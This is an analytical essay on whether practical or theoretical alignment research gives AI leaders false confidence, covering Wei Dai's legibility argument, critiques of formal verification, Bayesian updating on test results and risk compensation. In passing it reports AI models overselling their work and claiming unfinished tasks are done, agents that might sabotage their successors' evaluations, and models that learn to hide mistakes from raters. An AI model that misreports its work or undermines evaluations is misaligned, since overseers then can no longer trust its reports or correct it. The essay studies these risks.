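# What Evidence Could Show Whether Prosaic or Fundamental Alignment Research Breeds False Confidence

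## The two charges and what false confidence means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and which methods could solve it, and this disagreement has led to two charges of false confidence. One is that practical work on current models makes leaders feel safer than they are. The other is that ambitious theoretical programmes offer comforting hope without ever having to produce results.

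### Prosaic and fundamental work

Prosaic alignment work tries to make AI systems safe by training, testing and studying models of the kind that companies now build. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to a request, people mark the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. The first model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, cites this result in *What just happened?* (2026), his history of the field. A well-known weakness of RLHF is that it rewards what raters approve of, and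 raters cannot reliably judge work they do not understand.

Fundamental alignment work seeks a theory or a provable method of alignment before relying on current techniques. People in the field call its most ambitious programmes moonshots. One is Guaranteed Safe AI, proposed by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Zac Hatfield-Dodds summarises its three parts in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: a world model, which describes the system's surroundings; a safety specification, which lists what must never happen there; and a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification within that model. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the world model would describe what a given sequence does to living things, the specification would cap the risk of harm, and the machine would make only sequences proven to stay under that cap.

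Some projects fit neither label. Paul Christiano, who popularised the word "prosaic", used it to describe an AI system that developers build without any new insight into intelligence, but Ngo points out that readers can just as easily apply it to the alignment method. If someone uses a mathematical theory of agents to align an ordinary neural network, as Ngo hopes will happen, the system is prosaic but the method is not. Attempts to automate alignment research are also hard to classify, because a company uses current methods to train a current model to do the research, but the model might produce either a better filter or a theorem. Ngo adds that a model that is good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more powerful, so the project may belong partly to ordinary AI development. For questions about confidence, it helps to ask whether a leader would be basing a decision on a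 measurement of an existing model or on a method that somebody expects to have later.

### The charge against prosaic work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, made the best-known recent version of the first charge in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. He borrows the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He writes that most of the field has learned to "tackle problems which are easy, rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks" to human survival.

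Wentworth explains this by selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where its overseers could not catch a false report. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and gets some toy results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues. His funders keep supporting him because they can count outputs but cannot easily measure an effect on humanity's survival. Across the field, researchers therefore gather in the easy topics, whether or not those topics matter. Wentworth grants that on this model the easy topics could still be the right ones. He assumes they are the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere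 for the argument. He also adds a psychological explanation, in which a third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to approach it, flinches, and afterwards produces a rationale for easier work.

So far the complaint is about waste. One passage extends it to leaders, using a hypothetical chief executive named Sam who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and needs a safety strategy. He may want it as a "political fig leaf", or he may be sincerely worried but prone to rationalisation. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Readers in the field will connect these names with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about alignment, and Christiano. Eliezer's view rules out racing, while Paul's permits it on a loose reading. Sam adopts a version of Paul's view that is friendlier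 to racing than the original, and races.

The order of events there weakens the passage as an accusation against research, because Sam wants to race before he meets either adviser. If he would have raced without Paul, then Paul's work changed only his justification. The research is to blame only if some people like Sam would have slowed down without a respectable optimist to turn to, and Wentworth offers no evidence about how common such people are. He gives research a more active part in a later scenario, in the discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions* (2025). That discussion is about AI systems whose plausible but poor answers lead people into mistakes. The scenario is still a story about the future, but it contains the full charge of false confidence. A laboratory implements a non-solution, speeds up its AI's self-improvement, and finds out only later that it never solved the problem.

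Ngo's charge, made in August 2026, concerns the past and names people. He criticizes a circle of researchers whose approach he calls pragmatic alignment. He says they accepted almost any argument that building AI systems or joining AI companies would have good consequences, almost never called out the misuse of such arguments, and helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". One of his examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers its leader defending it as alignment work by arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project, and OpenAI later used much of the code in ChatGPT. Another example is Christiano's reputation. He had predicted the slow, continuous course of AI progress better than his rivals, and people took his record as a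 reason to trust OpenAI, where he worked, although his forecasts had not been about OpenAI's strategy.

That second example describes a mistaken inference from a researcher's success to a company's safety, but much of the rest of Ngo's essay concerns acceleration, which can do harm even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. He does not say with confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world. He argues more firmly that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power.

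Prosaic researchers answer that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or restricting what an untrusted model can do, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure in advance that it will. Critics state the first charge most plainly in forum threads, where they reply, usually in about a line, that such control methods make systems look safer than they are.

### The charge against moonshots

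No essay of comparable weight supports the second charge. People writing carefully under their real names have instead made a related complaint, that advocates of provable safety promise more than proofs can give.

Andrew Dickson made this argument at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof holds for a system of symbols, he argues, and applies to the physical world only if someone has modelled that world accurately. His best example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that flaws inside the landing software would not make it fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk, so perfect software would leave the other four fifths. Dickson thinks the prospects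 are worse in biology. In 2022 a leading group simulated one minimal cell for twenty minutes of simulated time, while he says that checking whether a new virus harms people would require simulating whole human bodies over years. The first commenter on the essay calls this uncharitable. The proposals include narrower aims, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and these do not require simulating a body.

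Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be part of the field's research, but says that many papers "substantially over-claim". He thinks a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather have researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. He also rejects the idea that formally verified software could replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

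*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the people behind the proposal's position paper, names Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques the writer knows of. Both are about what proofs can deliver. The charge of false comfort also requires that someone with power relaxed because a proof was supposedly on its way. That claim appears mainly in forum comments, where it is often mixed with other concerns. Some commenters warn that beautiful ideas make it easy for theorists to deceive themselves when no experiment checks them, but this is a worry about theorists, not people with power. Another says the hope of a clever technical solution emboldens the industry to charge ahead, but that criticism is aimed at alignment research in general, including prosaic work. The charge against moonshots may still be true, but its proponents have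 argued it less carefully than the charge against prosaic work has been argued, and they name fewer people and events that anyone could check.

### What counts as false confidence

False confidence is a decision-maker's belief that risk is lower than the available evidence warrants. A decision-maker is anyone who can train, release, fund, permit or stop an AI system. The warranted estimate, *w*, is the probability of serious harm that a well-informed, unbiased judge would give on the same evidence. If the decision-maker's own estimate, *b*, is lower than *w*, they have false confidence, and *w* − *b* measures how much. Outsiders cannot observe *b*, so in practice they use what the person states.

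Suppose a laboratory head and an ideal judge both estimate a model's risk at 20%, and the laboratory will release the model only if its head puts the risk below 10%. After a new safety technique is introduced, the ideal judge lowers the estimate to 15%, based on the evidence. The laboratory head is more impressed, lowers it to 5%, and releases the model. Some of that drop was justified, because the technique works somewhat and staying at 20% would have been too cautious. The error is the last ten points, and it mattered because it took the head's estimate below 10%. If the head had lowered the estimate to 12%, that would still have been false confidence, but the laboratory would not have released the model.

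A correct result can still produce false confidence. In Dickson's Mars figures, flawless software would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%. A manager who takes "proven correct" to mean "safe" underestimates the risk by nearly forty percentage points, even though every line of the proof is valid. A leader makes the same mistake by assuming that the result of a sound experiment on a current model also holds for a more capable successor.

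Nobody can look up *w*, and much of the disagreement is about its value. Wentworth thinks that the field has barely touched the hard problems, so he thinks the warranted estimate is still high and other people's calm is a mistake. Someone who thinks that prosaic methods are working finds the same calm reasonable. Two people can agree about what a laboratory head believes and still disagree about whether it is false confidence, because they disagree about how much progress alignment research has made.

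Justified optimism is easy to mistake for false confidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that Dalrymple, whose own proposal is a leading moonshot, cut his estimate of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Neither change shows an error by itself, so a critic who calls either one false confidence has to say what the evidence supported. A falling estimate may also reveal little about behaviour. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* (2026), the author's estimate of the danger has fallen over five years, partly because of progress in aligning language models, but the author guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done, wants the field's growth rate to more than double, and would like to gain more time.

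Public relations can look like false confidence without involving any. If Sam wants alignment research only for public relations, he knows the risk and hides it, and better evidence about alignment would not change what he does. The people he persuades may hold the false belief instead. Ngo recalls that in 2022 or 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that faster progress on algorithms would help to relieve a "compute overhang", a surplus of hardware that could make later progress dangerously abrupt. Ngo took this at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add hardware. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. This is Ngo's interpretation, and a change of plan or self-deception could also explain the events. One commenter under the essay thinks self-deception is the usual case, and that people's beliefs drift until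 the rewarding choice looks harmless far more often than people decide to do harm for money. If Ngo is right, Altman's argument wasn't evidence of what Altman believed, and the false belief was Ngo's. That belief was about Altman's sincerity, and no alignment result had produced it.

Research that is merely useless does a different kind of damage. If Bob's work on debate leads nowhere, his funders lose money and the field loses a few years of his time, whether or not anyone feels safer. Useless work creates false confidence only when someone with power counts it as protection.

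### Whose confidence matters

Laboratory heads decide whether to train and release AI systems, and officials can permit or forbid this. Funders choose which research gets done and, by investing, which companies grow. The public influences AI systems mostly through officials and through what it buys. Researchers usually advise, but some also build systems, which blurs the line between advising and deciding. For example, the people who joined WebGPT because it sounded like alignment work were making a small decision about a system.

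Both charges shift between the groups on this list. Wentworth begins with Bob's feeling of progress, moves to the funders who reward it, and ends with a chief executive, Sam, as though one complaint covered all three. But Bob's self-satisfaction can mislead Sam only if Sam listens to Bob. Ngo moves from the trust that alignment researchers placed in OpenAI to what OpenAI did. The link he proposes is the labour and legitimacy that researchers provided, which a company can use without its leaders becoming any calmer about risk. In the charge against fundamental research, showing that theorists overrate their own theorems does not show that ministers are falsely reassured, since a minister who has never heard of Guaranteed Safe AI cannot draw comfort from it.

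### The chain that both charges need

Written out in full, either charge makes four claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. A research result, or the promise of one, changes what a decision-maker believes about risk.
2. The new belief is wrong, in that it puts the risk below the warranted estimate.
3. The belief changes a decision.
4. The decision adds risk, compared with what the person would otherwise have done.

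When an argument needs every claim in a chain to be true, it is less likely to hold than any single claim. Someone who gives each of four claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24%.

Evidence for one link does little to support the others. Evidence that a safety technique fails on harder problems is relevant to the second link, but doesn't show whether any leader relied on the technique. The third link depends on how leaders treat problems they understand and problems they don't, a distinction the writer Wei Dai has also used in an argument. The fourth involves the history of RLHF, which is already disputed. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Ngo responds by citing the InstructGPT comparison, in which raters preferred the far smaller model. He also notes the researcher Beth Barnes's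 objection that this model was trained on the raters' own preferences, so the comparison probably overstates how good the model is.

The first link is where the two charges differ most in what anyone can check. A prosaic result usually has a publication date, so an investigator can compare what a laboratory head said or did in the weeks before and after it. The comfort in a moonshot would come from a proof that does not yet exist, so the nearest thing to a date is the day somebody announced or paid for the programme. A leader's calm on that day could have many other causes.

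## What each charge predicts that the other does not

To test the charge against prosaic work, an investigator needs an account of how a research result changes what a leader does. Wei Dai, an engineer who has long written about AI safety, gave the clearest one in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. When he tried to work out why, he decided that he really wanted philosophers to work on problems that company leaders do not yet understand, which he calls illegible. The essay drew praise and a long thread of objections, and illegible problems came up again in Forethought's 2026 interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

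### Wei Dai's argument

A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead anyway. Dai's legible examples are a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons and a model that says it wants humanity extinct. For xAI, Elon Musk's company, he suggests "wokeness". He gives no illegible example in the essay, because readers who couldn't see why it was a problem would assume it wasn't one. When a commenter pressed him, he pointed to a list of mostly philosophical questions.

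The argument has four steps:

1. Leaders hold back a system while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. Research that solves the problem removes the obstacle.
3. The system therefore comes out sooner.
4. Researchers have less time for the illegible problems, which were never going to delay the release.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. In Dai's view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

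Dai's argument applies even if the solution works. A laboratory could fix its bioweapons problem completely and still be wrong to release the model, because an illegible problem remains that its leader cannot see. Showing that safety techniques work would therefore answer Wentworth's story of a laboratory that relies on a non-solution, but not Dai's argument.

The argument also applies beyond prosaic work. In the thread, Dai applies it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long pessimistic about alignment, which tries to convince the public that misaligned AI could take over. If someone then makes an alignment breakthrough, he says, the public loses its reason to hold AI back while other problems remain unsolved. Moonshots aim for such a breakthrough, so a successful moonshot would face the same objection.

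But some prosaic work may escape this charge. One commenter pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control. On the commenter's reading, Shlegeris looks for problems that he understands and that laboratories do not yet work on, but will recognise by the time they are about to release a transformative system. Many prosaic researchers think executives overlook plenty of practical problems. If they are right, Dai's own reasoning supports their work. The dispute is then over which problems leaders understand today, and which they will come to understand without help as AI systems become more capable.

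### The halt assumption

Commenters most doubted the step that assumes leaders would hold back. One called it the halt assumption and gave a counterexample. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Others gave reasons to expect similar decisions. Software companies have shipped early, treating users as testers, ever since they could patch products on their own servers. One commenter thought competition would push leaders to release a system even if somebody had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

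The Grok case is weak evidence. The incident was embarrassing but killed nobody, and as another participant replied, current releases are just not that dangerous. A leader might reasonably ship a flawed chatbot and still stop a system that could end civilisation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes conduct that is harder to excuse: companies are giving AI agents a growing share of their own research and development, and aim to automate more, although nobody has a clear method for training models that reliably pursue their developers' intended goals. Because this delegation happens inside the company, it can go ahead before anyone decides to release a model. One of Dai's commenters had similarly pointed out that a disaster could begin during testing or training.

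Leaders may understand the alignment problem and carry on for money, for power or out of fear of rivals, as one commenter believes, in which case the halt assumption is false. Or they may not really understand it, in which case alignment as a whole is still illegible and the assumption can still hold. Dai's definition makes it hard to tell which explanation is right, because it counts a problem as legible partly by whether leaders would wait for a solution.

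He says the argument works if "legible problems" is replaced with problems that are actually likely to delay a release. The first step is then true by definition, and the argument's scope depends on which problems those are. If they are only bioweapons and offensive speech, the argument counts against research on those two but not against most prosaic work. If there are none, the argument applies to nothing. Only a record of actual release decisions can show which problems qualify.

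Carlsmith's new job shows why this matters. One commenter expected him to work on Anthropic's model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or anyone else would slow down because of a poor spec, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as fast but with a worse spec and a higher chance of an AI takeover. If so, the problem is important and leaders understand it, but solving it doesn't make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Even solving a problem that does delay releases may not change the date by itself. If a laboratory is waiting for solutions to two problems, it can't release any sooner until both are solved.

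Research on a legible problem can also fail in public, though Dai's second step assumes that it works. Another commenter gave the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. If defences against them keep failing, the published results give policymakers a reason for more caution.

### Whether illegible problems lose time

Even if release does come sooner, the illegible problems may be no less likely to be solved. Dai reports a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that some less legible problems have more legible ones as prerequisites. For example, scalable alignment, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, may require knowledge and skills that researchers can get only by aligning current models.

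Christiano himself argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it is hard to work productively on harder alignment problems without first putting basic solutions in place. He adds that if nobody has tried RLHF, a researcher who says it would not fix some speculative further problem will convince few people. Once engineers have tried RLHF and the problem remains, it is much easier to point to. On this account, solving a legible problem helps make the next one legible, which is the result Dai values most.

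They disagree about the relative size of two effects. Suppose that solving a legible problem brings release forward by *d* months, and that the knowledge gained saves *s* months of work on an illegible problem. The illegible problem is worse off only if *d* is greater than *s*. Dai thinks *s* is small or zero for the problems he cares about most. In his reply to Christiano, he questions the details of the dependency, then asks whether some problems even less legible than scalable alignment would be better to work on. Researchers may well learn something from RLHF about supervising stronger systems, but it is harder to see what they would learn from it about the foundations of ethics.

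A commenter argued that safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate problems in models deliberately trained to have them. The problems will be legible by then, which is also when researchers can make progress on them. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems on the assumption that they are equally tractable. If problems usually become easier to solve as they become more legible, a month of early work on an illegible problem is worth less than a month of later work on a legible one.

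### Wentworth's different worry

One reply seems to be Wentworth's, since another participant credits its main point to "JohnW". He writes that he does not worry much about progress on legible problems giving people unfounded confidence, but worries that the ways people make this progress often make the illegible problems worse. His central example is RLHF.

Dai asked why Wentworth did not worry about both. Wentworth said he distrusts arguments in which somebody makes a plainly good change, other people respond badly, and the conclusion is that nobody should make the change. He gave the usual reply, that "good things are good", but did not fully endorse it. Dai pointed out that the same reply would excuse people who make AI more powerful, since a capable system also does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities work was different because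 it directly builds a dangerous thing. Dai has the stronger argument on the general rule, since researchers cannot ignore how others will predictably use their work. But he has not shown that leaders respond to solved problems by releasing sooner.

The best-known recent essay against prosaic work ranks false confidence below another kind of harm, which can happen even when every leader's beliefs are accurate. For example, if RLHF teaches models to hide their mistakes from raters, those mistakes become harder to fix, whether or not any chief executive becomes more confident. The 2024 essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* complains in one sentence that RLHF advances AI and that it covers up misalignment, but only the cover-up could produce false confidence.

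### The matching argument against moonshots

The charge against moonshots needs a different mechanism, because an unfinished programme has no solution that could remove an obstacle. The most plausible one is postponement. For example, a minister might be able to require outside safety audits before any large training run. Her advisers tell her that a method for proving AI systems safe should be ready in four years, so she funds the research and drops the audit rule, which she thinks will soon be obsolete. Four years later the researchers have a theorem about small systems and a new target date, and she decides to wait again. A dangerous system is then built before the method is ready and without an audit.

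This is false confidence only if the minister overrated the programme's chances, and it adds risk only if she would have been willing to impose audits had she never heard of the programme. If she would have been unwilling anyway, the programme is only her excuse, as Paul's view may have been Sam's. The condition about audits plays the same role as the halt assumption in Dai's argument.

Climate policy is a detailed example. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson divide the history of international climate targets into five phases, from early talk of stabilising the climate to today's temperature goals. New technological promises, from nuclear power to carbon removal, accompanied the changing targets. They argue that this process allowed "policy prevarication" and left governments with little to show in emission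 cuts. In Carbon Brief's *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, McLaren says that each new framing of the target made room for new hopes of a technical solution, and that these hopes delayed immediate action to change behaviour and economies.

The parallel supports the mechanism without showing how strong it would be for AI. Even for climate, putting action off in this way is not the main reason for slow progress, according to the environmental magazine Ensia. Climate researchers can also see which future technologies are included in the models that governments use. Comparable evidence for AI would be a safety plan, budget or law that gives an expected proof as the reason for leaving out a present safeguard. Without such documents, a critic has to infer the reason from the delay, which could have many causes.

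Like theorists who hope for a future method, a company that expects its models to do alignment research later is relying on something it does not yet have. It plans to get there by training current models. Postponement is therefore evidence against moonshots only when the hoped-for method would come from a fundamental programme.

A similar debate exists about AI risk in general. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the "Distraction Argument", the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The complaint about moonshots differs in that the supposed distraction is hope for a future solution rather than fear of extinction. Both complaints assume that attention to the future reduces action in the present, but this needs evidence, because people who worry about the future may also do more now.

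### Predictions that separate the charges

The two mechanisms predict different things, and so do two rival accounts in which neither kind of research is to blame. In the first, research mostly raises alarm because studying AI systems keeps revealing faults. In the second, competition determines what laboratories do, regardless of the research findings.

| What to observe | If prosaic work breeds false confidence | If moonshots breed false confidence | If research mostly raises alarm | If competition decides | Does it separate the two charges? |
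|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated risk | Falls after a good result on a current model, further than the result justifies | Falls when someone announces or funds a programme, before any result | Rises as studies find faults | May move either way, but decisions do not follow | Yes |
| Setbacks in the research | Confidence drops when a trusted technique visibly fails | Confidence survives missed milestones and moves to a new date or programme | Alarm grows | Decisions stay the same | Yes |
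| Release timing | Release follows soon after a legible problem looks solved | Leaders put off a precaution for as long as the programme runs | Releases slip after bad findings | Releases follow rivals' releases | Yes |
| Later failures | Come from problems that tests on current models missed | Come from dangers that a postponed precaution would have stopped | Are milder than leaders feared | Come from risks that leaders knew about and accepted | Only by cause: both predict more harm than leaders expected |
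| End of a programme | Caution returns with the next model, because nobody can show that its problems are solved | Caution returns because there is nothing left to wait for | Caution fades as warnings stop | Nothing changes | No, unless hope moves to another programme |

Some examples already support the alarm account. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputed the view that current systems genuinely try to do what they should. It says these systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check. This observation gives leaders a reason to worry more, and it comes from existing models, which are what prosaic research ordinarily studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether existing research directions will be enough as systems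 become more capable. These two documents give leaders little cause to relax, but leaders also read their own laboratories' test results, and published warnings cannot show which source they believe.

Failures alone are poor evidence of false confidence, because safety work could make the first disaster larger without anyone holding a mistaken belief. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb but cannot save her, so she will fall from higher. The argument about AI assumes that a serious failure, such as an event that directly kills 10,000 people, will definitely happen. It also assumes that the expected damage grows with the power of the system that first fails, and that safety measures delay the first failure until systems are more powerful. If we should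 also avoid making things worse, it follows that we should not provide the safety measures.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose a measure doubles the damage of the first disaster. If a disaster is certain either way, expected damage doubles. If the measure also halves the chance of any disaster, expected damage stays the same, and any larger reduction makes the measure worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues use the term "optimists" for people who reject the assumption. They reply to the optimists that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, that near-perfect safety gets ever harder to achieve while causing damage takes no precision, and that when safety and danger are closely matched, a temporary lead for danger is enough for disaster. These are reasons to doubt that safety can become perfect, but they do not show that failure is certain.

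They also consider people who accept that a failure will come but want to limit its damage, as a net would for the climber, and people who think the lessons from a failure may justify the harm. No one in these cases underestimates the risk. Nor does anyone in cases of offsetting behaviour, where people take more risk because a protection has made each risky act safer. An investigator would therefore need a record of what leaders believed beforehand to count a large, late disaster as evidence of false confidence.

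### How far a good result should lower the estimate

A good result should usually lower a leader's estimate somewhat, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose alignment is either tractable or not, and serious harm follows only if it is not. A leader begins with a 30% chance that it is not, so the risk is 30%. Then a new technique passes an important test. If alignment is tractable, the chance of such a result was 0.8. If it is not, the chance was 0.4. Bayes's rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, puts the new risk at

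(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68,

or about 18%. A leader who drops from 30% to 18% has made no mistake.

If current models are too weak to show the hard part of the problem, the technique would probably have passed even if alignment were intractable, so the 0.4 should be 0.7. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk is 0.21 / 0.77, or about 27%. The leader who says 18% is then almost ten points too confident after the same test result.

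The two camps disagree about those likelihoods. Someone who thinks prosaic methods are working expects failure to show up early, which makes a pass informative, while someone who agrees with Wentworth expects current models to pass either way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives Wentworth's view some support. It finds that evaluations increasingly struggle to tell misaligned agents from aligned ones, and warns that agents could sabotage the tests of their successors. Researchers can measure part of what is in dispute by training models with a known flaw and counting how often they pass. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintended one, so the measured rate could make the tests look better than they are.

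Investigators can sometimes detect a leader's errors without settling the likelihoods. If a pass lowers a leader's estimate of the risk, a failure should raise it. With the optimist's figures of 0.8 and 0.4, a failed test should raise the risk from 30% to about 56%. With the pessimist's 0.8 and 0.7, it should rise to about 39%. A leader who drops to 18% after a pass, but who would have stayed at 30% after a failure and asked the team to try again, is reasoning badly whichever camp is right. Investigators could check for this by asking leaders, before a test, what they would conclude from each outcome.

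Counting the same evidence twice is another error of this kind. Two independent passes at 0.8 and 0.4 would justify lowering the risk to about 10%. If the second test repeats the first on a similar model and would almost always give the same result, the risk stays close to the 18% justified by one pass. A long list of passed tests can therefore reassure a leader far more than it should, even when every test was sound.

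The calculation works differently for moonshots. An announcement is about equally likely whether or not alignment is tractable, since hopeful people start programmes in either case. The warranted risk estimate should therefore stay near 30%, and a leader who relaxes in response has almost certainly relaxed too much. Milestones are more informative. If a programme had a 50% chance of meeting its first target in a tractable world and a 10% chance in an intractable one, a miss should raise the risk to about 44%. If the chances were 10% and 5%, a miss should raise it to just 31%. Missing such an unlikely target proves little, but a programme with so little chance of success never gave anyone a good reason to postpone other precautions.

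### What would count against each charge

Dai's version of the charge against prosaic work would be hard to defend if laboratories released systems just as quickly whether or not they had solved the well-understood problems. The broader version would lose support if leaders lowered their risk estimates no further than independent judges with the same evidence did, or if they raised them after failures as readily as they lowered them after successes. It would also lose support if releases slowed after safety research, unless the delay was only the time needed to run the tests.

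The charge against moonshots would be weaker if the governments and funders that back theoretical programmes adopted as many present safeguards as similar ones that do not. People who care about safety may be more likely both to fund moonshots and to demand audits, so a fair comparison would have to match backers and non-backers on how worried they were to begin with. The charge would also be weaker if leaders tightened their precautions after missed milestones, or if those precautions stayed the same when a programme ended.

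The two charges can both be true because they can concern different people. A laboratory head may put too much trust in test results while a minister puts too much trust in a promised proof. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that training, verification and the guardrails around a deployed model all leave important kinds of failure open. In one example, a model is asked to build a secure chat application and forbidden to attack any software. It notices an unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and writes an odd workaround to avoid it. The model has obeyed its instructions, but anyone who studies the workaround may learn where the flaw is. The paper also argues that rare failures add up with use. If a system fails on one task in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent tasks is about 63%. If the paper is right, a leader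 who is fully reassured by either kind of research is mistaken, but its argument cannot show that any leader is.

Both charges can also be false. Suppose the laboratory head puts the risk at 20%, independent judges agree, and the company releases the model because a rival is about to release its own. The minister also puts the risk at 20%, has never expected a proof in time, and rejects audits because she fears the industry will move abroad. Both decisions may be terrible, but better-calibrated beliefs about alignment would not have changed either.

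## How better safety could raise total risk without any false belief

A leader who judges the risk of an AI system correctly can still respond to a safety advance by moving faster, which can raise total risk. Economists often call this offsetting behaviour the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who published a study of car safety rules in 1975. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* says his tentative explanation was that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in any given accident. Such a driver may know exactly how well his seat belt works and choose to give up some of its protection to arrive sooner.

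Taking more risks does not always cancel a safety gain. Econlib also cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race went up. *Notes on risk compensation* acknowledges that many studies in other fields have found little or no offsetting, though its author thinks slow changes in habits may hide some of it.

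Offsetting and false confidence need different remedies. Better information would correct a leader who underestimates the risk, but a leader who is offsetting already has that information.

### The arithmetic of more deployments

Suppose a laboratory plans ten deployments, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. A new safety technique then halves the risk of each deployment to 1%. If the laboratory still makes ten deployments, the total risk falls to 9.6%. If it makes 25, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22.2%, which is higher than before the technique. The total risk is about the same as before if the laboratory doubles its deployments to 20 (18.2%), and higher if it makes 21 (19.0%).

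These figures assume that deployments fail independently, but systems from one laboratory may well share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that a single hidden flaw exists, and if it does, every deployment fails. The chance of disaster is then 2% however many deployments the laboratory makes, or 1% with a technique that halves it. Real deployments probably fall between full independence and this extreme, so the break-even number is probably higher than twenty.

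A laboratory can also cancel the safety gain without deploying more often. If it uses the technique to release ten systems that are more capable, and each again carries a 2% risk, the total risk is back at 18.3%.

The leader may know all this and still go ahead, because 25 deployments bring in more money, or do more good, than ten. Outsiders who share the danger but not the benefits can reasonably object to that choice, but not on the grounds that the leader miscalculated.

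### One laboratory with correct beliefs

The arithmetic leaves open why a leader would choose 25 deployments rather than fifteen. *Notes on risk compensation* answers this kind of question with a model of a single laboratory that has no rivals and makes no mistakes. People outside the laboratory do an amount *S* of safety work. The laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the laboratory, and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value its people place on a world without AI. The laboratory therefore maximises

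e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

and the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI at all if *S* is less than *k*.

If *k* is zero, the laboratory raises capability in step with safety, and the chance of survival stays at e⁻¹, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is positive, which the author considers the more typical case, more safety work makes survival less likely. The table uses *k* = 1, and its last column also assumes that no capability above 3 is available or worth having.

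| Safety work, *S* | Capability chosen without a limit | Survival without a limit | Survival with capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

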